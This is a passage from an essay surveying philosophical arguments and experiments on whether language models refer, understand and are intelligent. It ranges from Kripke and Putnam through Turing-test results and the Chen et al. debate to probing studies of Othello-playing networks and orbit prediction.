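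An intention of this kind does seem necessary. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains that Saul Kripke, another founder of externalism, required each link in the chain of speakers to preserve the reference. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark got the word from the community but isn't using it to refer to the emperor. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that Putnam required speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as other speakers do, and calls for experiments on whether models can defer to people in this way.

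One sign of deference is how a speaker responds to correction. If Putnam's speaker calls a tree a beech and a botanist tells him it is an elm, he will take it back, because he meant to use "beech" as botanists do. Models often accept corrections too, and those with web access can look up how experts use a word. But they sometimes also give way to a user who is wrong, and a speaker who deferred to everyone equally would not be deferring to experts. Models behave like members of the linguistic community in some conversations and just agree with the user in others, so membership looks like a matter of degree.

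Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with other people is a screen that displays text and sends messages directly from his brain. If he learned to converse normally, most people would probably accept that he could refer to Peano. This supports the claim that reference does not require seeing or touching the thing. It gives less support to the claim that language models belong to a speech community, because Izzy is human, and readers naturally assume he has intentions and wants to get out.

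**Words and speakers.** A photocopy of Luke's message is also about Peano, but nobody thinks that the photocopier refers to him. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself does. The culture-as-intelligence view needs more than words that refer, since defenders of the tool view can agree that a model's words refer, just as the words on a catalogue card refer to a book. Unlike a photocopier, a model produces sentences that nobody has written before, but showing that it understands them would require knowing something about how it uses them.

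Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look at the model's internal states. They point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their thoughts about it are still about uranium because of what others have told them. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they give two conditions for an internal state to be about something. It must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of other people. It must also have survived evolution, learning or training because carrying that information was useful. They think models can meet the second condition when developers train them to give accurate answers, since the world determines which answers are accurate. A state whose function is to track the facts can fail to do so, which means that, on this theory, a model can be wrong about the world and not only about the next word.

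The weak point in the second condition is who decides what counts as accurate. If human raters reward an answer because it sounds true, training preserves whatever made it sound true, which may be a popular myth. The condition is easier to meet where the raters know the facts or a program can check them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters here, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly decline to say that models understand anything, so *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what successful reference achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Successful reference at least removes one argument against understanding, namely that a model's states could not possibly be about uranium because the model has only read about it.

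Borrowed reference is the most useful of these replies for the culture-as-intelligence view, because it extends the claim that people depend on one another from their skills to the meanings of their words. If every word required direct contact with what it refers to, most people could not talk about uranium, Peano or beeches. But as Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge, a text-trained model depends completely on other people for its connection to the world, and a person does not. A woman who has only read about uranium ore learned "heavy" by lifting things and "yellow" by looking at them, while a text-trained model learned those words from text as well. If someone handed her a piece of the ore, she might not know what it was, but she could notice how heavy it was for its size.

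## The case for judging by performance, and its critics

Employers, teachers and chess opponents judge a person's intelligence by what she does, and rarely ask how her words came to refer to things. On the performance view, people should judge machines the same way. The mathematician Alan Turing suggested this in 1950, when he replaced the question "can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing thought nobody would then have grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine.

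Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, played this game with recent models. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, each of whom played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with the human and machine witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes and then decided which was human. Some models received only minimal instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some recent news and details of the game. Others were also given the *persona* of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. To check that interrogators could spot a poor imitation, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

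| System | Instructions | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its own rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with a persona to be the human more often than they judged the actual humans to be, and so more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Interrogators still picked GPT-5 over the human 59% of the time in a later experiment with 205 new participants and longer, 15-minute conversations, but they picked ELIZA only 17% of the time.

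The result depended heavily on the persona; GPT-4.5 did half as well without it. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, concluded that models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The persona also resembles a trick used in 2014 by a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which fooled some judges by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose age and poor English excused its odd answers. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that passes has to seem more human than real people do in at least half of its games.

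That is a good reply if the question is whether models can imitate people, but not if it is whether they are intelligent. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a machine can lose by knowing too much. Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Passing it is fair evidence that a model can hold a conversation and meet people's expectations, but weak evidence of how well it reasons.

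### From behaviour to general intelligence

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, rely on much more than conversation. The four, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

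1. People attribute general intelligence to one another on the basis of behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
2. It would be unfair to demand more of a machine.
3. Current models perform as well as many people whom everyone considers intelligent, and often better.
4. So current models have general intelligence.

The case for judging intelligence by performance is an *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting the explanation that best accounts for the evidence. If a stranger gives good answers to new questions about physics, contracts and cooking, general intelligence explains this better than luck does.

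Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence in the article by Chen and colleagues. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues argue that the best models had already reached the first two levels and that the third is unnecessary because hardly any humans reach it. Their conclusion therefore depends largely on which humans set the standard. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on the article, objects that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

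The article also takes up the common objections to machine intelligence. One is that models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text and must therefore fail on truly new problems. The olympiad results count against this, because the problems are written new each year. A more careful version is that models only *interpolate*, or handle cases that lie between examples they have seen. In a discussion of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* on Leiter Reports, a philosopher's blog, one reader defended this version but admitted that most of what people do, even in science, is interpolation too.

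Another reader doubted that the word still has a definite meaning. If a doctor records only height and weight, most new patients will fall between earlier ones. If she records thousands of measurements, almost every new patient will have some unusual combination of them, and in that sense will lie outside the earlier data. A language model's inputs vary in far more ways than this. The parrot objection has also become much weaker since February 2026, because AI systems have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

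Another objection is that language models lack a world model. Chen and colleagues answer, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen under different conditions. The reader, Ali Hasan, noticed that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese room. If Searle's rulebook also let him answer correctly, in Chinese, whether a man who didn't pay for a burnt hamburger would have paid if it had not been burnt, the room would have a world model of restaurants by this definition. Most people who ask about world models want to know what produces the predictions, so the definition assumes the performance view rather than supporting it.

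Chen and colleagues also reject the complaint that models understand only words. A contributor to the Leiter Reports discussion defended the complaint by citing a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label five of its body parts. The drawings were quite good, but a label such as "ear" might point to a foot. Any small child knows where an animal's ears are, and people seldom write it down. Another contributor blamed the way developers had attached separately trained image systems to language models, and expected the fault to disappear within one to three years. If that is right, the labelling errors show a weakness of particular models rather than a limit on what such systems can learn.

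Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. They say that people would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to them only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous that their own definition mentions almost all human cognitive tasks, and that some of these involve controlling one's movements. Hawking is also a weak example for anyone who thinks bodies matter for learning, because he could walk and handle things until he was a young man. The alien is a better example, though it too presumably grew up in a physical environment.

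On agency, they compare models with the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when consulted. They argue that a being that answered every question accurately would be intelligent even if it never did anything unasked. Another Daily Nous reader, Will Conner, objected that one may plausibly hold that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, citing Legg and Hutter, similarly say that the original definitions of artificial general intelligence required autonomous, goal-directed behaviour. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the environment supplies the reward, so an agent can score highly without choosing a goal of its own. The Oracle comparison seems right about intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense, though it would not satisfy someone who, like Gopnik, is asking about agents.

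### The same answers for different reasons

Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that similar answers can come from very different processes. They give the example of pigeons that researchers trained in the 1960s to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons also succeeded with new photographs, but few would conclude that the birds could reason flexibly about people. One of the researchers behind this line of criticism wrote in Scientific American that models often match human responses "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning".

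Their main evidence comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose experts check outlets for accuracy, editorial standards and openness about ownership. The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates as unreliable. They did worse on the reliable outlets, and two models classed about a third of these as unreliable.

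Some of the results suggest shortcuts. Among outlets that NewsGuard rates as reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than others, perhaps because extreme language and misinformation often occur together in the training text. Gemini also did nearly as well with only the web address as with the homepage, scoring 0.78 and 0.86 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It had evidently learned something about many outlets beforehand. But people also judge familiar newspapers by reputation, and doing so is usually sensible.

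Loru and colleagues then compared Gemini with 50 people in Rome who had no training in checking sources. Each person chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at six Italian news sites and read up to two articles on each. They then rated each site as reliable or unreliable. Gemini followed the same steps, and the comparison covered 27 sites.

Both the people and the model nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the model favoured openness about ownership, which professional fact-checkers also look at, while people gave more weight to tone and writing style. The model rejected all the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable, along with many good ones. The people's verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's.

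The model and the participants judged differently, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer the participants' way. Loru and colleagues suggest that people rank by understanding and deliberation while the model uses word associations, but the rankings alone cannot show this. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that people withheld judgment when the evidence was thin. That would be an advantage, but the published article does not report it, and its participants had to finish with a yes or a no.

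Later developments have weakened two of their other criticisms. They wrote in early 2026 that models struggle with long chains of reasoning. They also discounted AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the models had mostly searched for and recombined known techniques, and that some of the problems were open only because few people had tried them. AI has since solved more famous problems, and neglect cannot explain why those were open. Their complaint that high scores may not carry over to ordinary work is harder to dismiss. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. But that is a forecast, and firms that organise work badly can also get little out of intelligent employees.

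### A machine that looks up every reply

Even if every experiment of this kind favoured the models, "intelligent" would still mean more than behaving in a certain way. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He imagines a machine that holds conversations from a table. Its programmers have written a sensible reply to everything an interrogator might type, then to everything she might type next, and so on up to a fixed length. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the reply stored beside it.

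A machine that takes its replies from a lookup table could pass Turing's test, but any intelligence in those replies would be the programmers'. Most people will see a flaw in Legg and Hutter's measure, since it does not distinguish this machine from a person. The philosopher Tim Maudlin used the lookup table as an objection to Chen and colleagues in both blog discussions.

How large would the table have to be? In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, a typical conversation had 22 messages, about 11 of them from the interrogator. Suppose each of hers was 40 characters long. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit of information per letter, so each further character roughly doubles the number of plausible messages. That makes $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, messages of this length. The table needs an entry for every sequence of 11 of them:

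$$(2^{40})^{11} = 2^{440} \approx 3 \times 10^{132}$$

The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. A table of replies to the interrogator's opening message alone would need about as many entries as Kimi K2 has weights. The estimate also leaves out nonsense messages, though interrogators who typed random letters or strange remarks were among the most successful in the five-minute games.

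A real machine cannot pass by storing every conversation, so it must be able to produce suitable replies in conversations that nobody has written down. That ability is much of what one wants from an intelligent speaker. Maudlin answers that the size of the table does not matter, because the example is about what "intelligent" means. He is right that the word does not mean performing well, but good performance can still be evidence of intelligence, just as a fever gives a doctor reason to suspect an infection even though a patient can have either without the other. Maudlin adds that language models show how small an unintelligent system with good outputs can be, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

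Maudlin's better argument is that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the evidence, including what people know about how a machine was made. A shopper in an ordinary grocery can recognise real fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough once she learns that a large team has spent years making convincing imitations. He therefore sees no bias in drawing different conclusions from the same answers depending on whether a person or a computer gave them.

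For example, suppose able students get full marks on an exam 90% of the time and weak ones 1% of the time. Full marks then multiply the odds that a student is able by 90. But if the questions have leaked, weak students may get full marks just as often as able ones, and the teacher learns nothing from the result. Models are trained on so much text that many published tests resemble leaked exams. A teacher who suspects a leak can still learn what students are able to do by setting new questions. Similarly, Maudlin's argument justifies stricter tests for machines than for people, but good results on unfamiliar problems should still count as evidence.

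In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat minds and models as two black boxes, although only the mind is one. Engineers built the models, he says, and know that they work through statistical training to predict tokens. He argues that this already explains what models do without any appeal to intelligence, and that establishing general intelligence would require behaviour the known mechanism could not fully explain.

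But no machine could meet this condition, since everything a machine does results from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would fail to meet it too, yet they would still be intelligent. Token prediction also explains little about a model's abilities, because the same principle produced GPT-2, which reasoned poorly, and much better models since. Leon Bergen, a linguist who is one of Chen's co-authors and not the Bergen of the Turing test, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci is right that people can learn about a model from its construction as well as from its answers, but its construction only partly explains what it can do.

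### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long had to infer abilities from behaviour, and they distinguish *performance*, what someone does on a given test, from *competence*, the underlying capacity the test is meant to reveal. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the subject but panic and perform badly. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction, as *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers mostly apply it to models' successes, which they explain away, while taking models' failures at face value.

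There are good reasons to be suspicious when a model performs well. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a study of medical AI in which models still answered accurately when key information was missing, yet became unreliable after small changes to the questions. Accurate answers without that information raise doubts about how the models reached them.

Failures can be just as misleading. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside one another. The psychologist Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback on the task, while the models were tested without any. When he gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

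The wording of a question can also hide what a model knows. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' grammar in two ways. They asked models which of two sentences was better, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and they checked which sentence a model gave the higher probability. Models often did better on the second test, because a speaker can follow a rule of grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

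A model sometimes fails a test only because it was given too little computation. Huginn, an experimental network, can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence in which someone putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". Its weights were the same throughout, so a test that allowed only a few repetitions would have underrated it.

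Defenders of a model could abuse this reasoning, since some excuse is available for almost any failure. In one kind of puzzle, ABC becomes ABE and the solver has to say what happens to MNO. Models did well on such puzzles, but they did worse when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the order of the alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly, so the failure is weak evidence about their ability to reason by analogy. People have to keep track of positions too, though a printed alphabet makes this easy. The excuse is acceptable if models succeed once they can count with a program and if counting is separate from the ability in question, but without such evidence it is only a guess.

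People also overrate themselves in these comparisons. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word *anthropofabulation* for judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of human competence. For instance, linguists may excuse a person's grammatical error as a slip but treat a model's error as proof that it never learned the rule. A fair comparison would judge the model against what people actually do under the same conditions.

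Millière and Rathkopf also criticise the assumption that a model lacks competence whenever it works differently from a person. A network that has learned a general method of addition, rather than just memorised individual sums, can add even if no human adds that way. On this account the process matters, as Block held, but it should be judged by how widely it works, not by its resemblance to human thinking. This answers part of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' objection, since a difference in process would count against a model only if it made the model less reliable or less flexible.

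Finding out which process a network uses may require looking inside it. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks first memorised the examples and then gradually developed a general method. For a while the memorised answers interfered with that method, so the networks kept failing on new sums even though they already contained a method for solving them.

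## What text alone can teach about the world

If understanding depends on the senses, a system that has learned only from text might do well with "treaty" and "prime number" but should go wrong with colours, textures, tastes and movements, which people learn about by seeing, touching and doing. If people's writing contains the structure of the world they live in, as Lupyan and colleagues hold, the system should learn much about these too. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke predicted a similar failure in people. He thought a blind man who heard that marigolds are yellow could repeat it correctly and still suppose that "yellow" was the flower's texture.

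### People who have never seen

Marina Bedny, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, has tested Locke's prediction in a series of experiments. For *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), 20 people blind from birth and a group of sighted people sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The correlation between the two groups' sorting, which would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put the swan, the sheep and the polar bear in a white pile and the pig and the flamingo in a pink one, but the blind participants' piles showed no such pattern.

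This would be odd if blind people learned about appearance by remembering what others tell them, because colour is the easiest of the three to describe. The sighted participants used fewer words for it and agreed on them more. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For example, blind participants judged bats to have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. Knowing an animal's kind helps people infer whether it has fur or feathers, but is little help with its colour.

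Blind people know a lot about how colour works. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, cite earlier work in which blind and sighted participants both thought that two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars, although only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, while all the sighted ones did. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, adds that blind people can make such inferences about new objects if they know their category.

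Hauptman and colleagues then asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 to guess how many colours each of 60 objects would have. Half were objects that benefit from being colourful, such as a fairy tale book or fruit sweets. The other half had similar shapes but no such reason to be colourful, such as an instruction manual or painkillers. On average, sighted individuals' guesses correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and blind individuals' guesses correlated with that group's at 0.59. GPT-4's guesses correlated at about 0.5 with those of individuals, whether blind or sighted.

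The explanations differed more than the numbers. A sighted participant mentioned the fairy tale books at home, while a blind participant reasoned that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 supported its guess about instruction manuals with the phrase "Most I've seen", although the researchers describe this version as trained only on text. A sighted person would write the same phrase, so it is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

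Hauptman and colleagues also measured how much more colourful people thought one object was than another of the same shape. On this finer measure, GPT-4's judgements correlated fairly well with those of blind people (0.6), but their correlation with those of sighted people (0.23) was too weak to distinguish from chance. These figures are rough because there were only 30 pairs of objects, but they suggest that GPT-4 and blind people relied on some of the same evidence.

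Some of that evidence is very indirect. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, to predict which adjectives blind and sighted people associate with which colours. Embeddings trained on fiction predicted these associations best, and did better than GPT-4. Their information about colour came mainly from indirect links, in which a colour and an adjective tend to appear with the same third word rather than with each other.

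However, information that a computer can extract from text may be of little use to a person. Replying to claims of this kind in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) deny that blind people learn the typical colours of animals from how sighted people talk. The weak agreement on colour in the sorting task fits their view. But GPT-4 correctly answers that aardvarks are brown and axolotls are pink. It has far more text to draw on than a person does and a better memory for isolated facts, so it has less need to work out an object's appearance from its purpose.

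Blind people show that a person can know a good deal about colour without having seen any, though they are an imperfect stand-in for a text-trained model because they still have their other senses. Some evidence suggests that this knowledge is more than a poor substitute for the sighted kind. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* describes brain research that found colour knowledge derived from language in both blind and sighted people. Sighted people also had a second form, derived from vision.

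### Colours, pitches and tastes

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) introduces an experiment on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a story about explorers who reach a planet whose inhabitants have died out and left only a huge archive of text. How much could the explorers learn about what the inhabitants saw and heard? In the experiment, the researchers described two colours, sounds or flavours to a model in text and asked it to rate their similarity from 0 to 1. Each prompt included three examples of people's ratings. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair and compared the averages with human judgements.

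| What the model compared | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

GPT-4 matched the human ratings of consonants and pitch about as well as people matched one another, so the figure for consonants is better than it looks. When the researchers split the listeners into two groups, the groups' ratings had a correlation of only 0.46 for consonants, compared with 0.90 for pitch. GPT-4 could not have memorised either set of ratings, because the researchers had only just collected them. The models' answers also reproduced some well-known features of human perception. Their similarity ratings arranged colours in a wheel and were especially high for notes an octave apart, as Western listeners' ratings are.

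The colour result needs some caution, because a model could get quite far by comparing numbers. The models received colours as codes such as #FF0000, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light. But when asked for colour names in Russian, which has separate basic words for dark and light blue, GPT-4 divided the blues roughly as Russian speakers do. Comparing numbers does not explain this, because the codes were the same as in English. GPT-4 could have learned the division from Russian speakers' writing. It was less accurate with turquoise, which it chose for 46 of 330 colours, while people chose it for 15.

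The codes also show that text is less cut off from the world than the thought experiments about dictionaries suggest. A screen that receives #FF0000 displays red. A model that connects the word "red" with this code has learned more than how "red" relates to other words, even though it has never seen the screen.

### Smells, movements and feelings

The models did worst on timbre and taste, which are hard to put into numbers. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked for such weak spots across 4,442 words. In two earlier projects, thousands of people had rated these words on scales such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, how strongly they experience the thing it names by smell or touch, and how much they use their hands or feet with it. The researchers gave four models the same instructions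 and checked on which scales a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other, as far as the data could show.

| Model | Non-sensory scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The failures are where defenders of grounding would expect them. Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about how they move, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. More writing about movement would help if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

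A later experiment gives some support to the first. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, further on people's ratings of how they experience words through the senses and movement. They measured whether the model and people placed the same words close together. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72 on English words. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 on the English words and improved the model's ratings for movement, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. Since the model cannot have acquired a sense of touch from a list of numbers, it probably already had much of the relevant information but was using it badly.

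A less flattering explanation is that the model learned how people fill in rating scales, and Wu and colleagues found some evidence for this too. Training the model on similar material in question-and-answer form did little to improve its ratings. A person who had absorbed the knowledge could usually still use it when the form of the question changed. But the transfer from Dutch to English and from the senses to movement suggests that the model learned something more general than a format, though not something it could use everywhere.

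*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found that the form of the question had an even larger effect. The researchers gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, abstract nouns such as "justice" and asked what came to mind. A person who hears "art" may think of a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The models produced more words that merely go with the noun, and fewer emotions and inner states, than people did. When the researchers compared the share of answers in each category for each noun, the best model's correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

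When the researchers instead asked the same models to rate nouns on scales such as emotion, taste and morality, the best correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, compared with about 0.87 between people. The models could rate how people experience a word when asked directly, but their free answers reflected little of this. Chlapanis and colleagues think that more text and larger models may not close the gap. Part of the gap seems to come from the later stages of training, because models that had only been pre-trained were moderately closer to people.

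This gap may not be a failure of understanding. A judge and a prisoner might list very different things under "justice", even though both know what the word means. The experiment shows that models' associations are not typical of people's, but not that models reason badly about justice. The difference in associations matters to anyone who wants to use models in place of human participants.

### Looking for a board inside a network

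All these experiments rely on a system's answers, which might be good even if the system has no internal picture of its subject. So researchers have looked for such a picture, or *world model*, inside the network. A board game makes this easier because researchers know exactly what its world contains.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and had it predict a legal next move. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. The network received only the names of squares, without the board, the colours or the rules. It could have learned either which moves tend to follow which or how to keep track of the discs.

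To find out which, they recorded the activity inside the network and trained a second, much smaller network, called a *probe*, to identify what was on each square from that activity. The probe was highly accurate, but a probe might work out the board from clues that the main network never uses. So the researchers also changed the activity to match a board on which one disc was the other colour. The network then tended to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. This is much better evidence of a world model, because it shows that the network was using the information the probe had found.

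Simple probes had failed, and the reason turned out to be instructive. A *linear* probe can only add up the network's signals with different weights. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network does not store discs as black or white. It stores them as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The two descriptions are connected by

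$$c = m \times t$$

- $c$ is the colour of the disc: $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white.
- $m$ is its owner: $+1$ if it belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent.
- $t$ is the turn: $+1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is.

No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ gives their product, so a linear probe could not find the colours. When the researchers instead trained the probe to detect whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, it could read the whole board. The network's makers had not thought of describing the board this way, which is convenient because the rules are the same for both players. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a single-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven kinds of language model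 and reached accuracies of up to 99%.

These experiments show that a network trained to predict sequences can learn more than which symbol follows which. They are less informative about ordinary text, because a list of Othello moves determines the position of every disc, while a newspaper report of a flood leaves out nearly everything about the water.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict well without finding the principle behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. In these simulations, as in Newton's physics, the paths follow from the law of gravity:

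$$F = \frac{G\, m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the network had learned this law, a few examples should have been enough to teach it to predict forces as well. But the forces it predicted were wrong. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described these predictions, they got one that made no physical sense, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

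The comparison with human science counts less against the network than it may seem to. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and he is still credited with understanding something about planets. But Kepler had one set of rules for all the planets, while the network seems to have had separate methods that each worked for some cases. The experiment also shows that accurate prediction is weak evidence of understanding causes.

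Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on new tasks about the Othello board. It tended to treat two different positions as the same if they allowed the same next moves. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because the network may represent the board but rely mostly on the part of it that its training rewarded.

Relying on shortcuts can cause errors when conditions change. In earlier work with other colleagues, Vafa trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It nearly always gave valid routes, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, forcing detours, the share of valid routes fell to about two-thirds. A driver with a roughly correct map would have done much better.

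Neither network learned from human writing, so the results are limited evidence about language models. A language model does not have to discover gravity from orbits, because its training text includes Newton's law and many worked examples. But being able to state a law is different from recognising when it applies. Vafa and colleagues gave general-purpose language models from 2025 some of the planetary data with a few of the forces, and they did not recover the law either.

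### What images add

If text-only models fall short because they lack sensory input, training on pictures should help most with things people see. Xu and colleagues found this pattern when they compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM, treating GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on images as well as text. The gains were largest on the scales most linked to vision, which include how easily people can imagine something and how much they experience it by touch. The strength of a scale's link to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in gains for the OpenAI models, but only 26% for Google's.

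Other studies have found no such pattern. In the experiment by Marjieh and colleagues, GPT-4 improved on the average of the older models by about as much for pitch and taste as for colour, so they attribute the improvement to better training on text. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that GPT-4 rated words in a more human-like way than GPT-4o, a later model that OpenAI designed to handle images and sound. GPT-4o mini also accepts images, but before Wu and colleagues trained it further, its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight correlated slightly negatively with people's own ratings.

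These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of images, because the models also differ in size, training text and later training. Researchers also disagree about how to classify GPT-4. Xu and colleagues count it as trained on images, while Hauptman and colleagues count the version they used as trained on text alone. A fair test would compare two networks that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

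Researchers can also compare networks trained on different materials. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that as networks improve, they represent the world in more similar ways, whether they learn from text or from images. They gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. For each item, they listed the others that each network placed nearest to it and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap is high if, for example, both networks place a lighthouse near the same harbours and cliffs. Better language models overlapped more with vision models. Huh and colleagues attribute this to both kinds of network learning about the same reality, one through text and the other through images.

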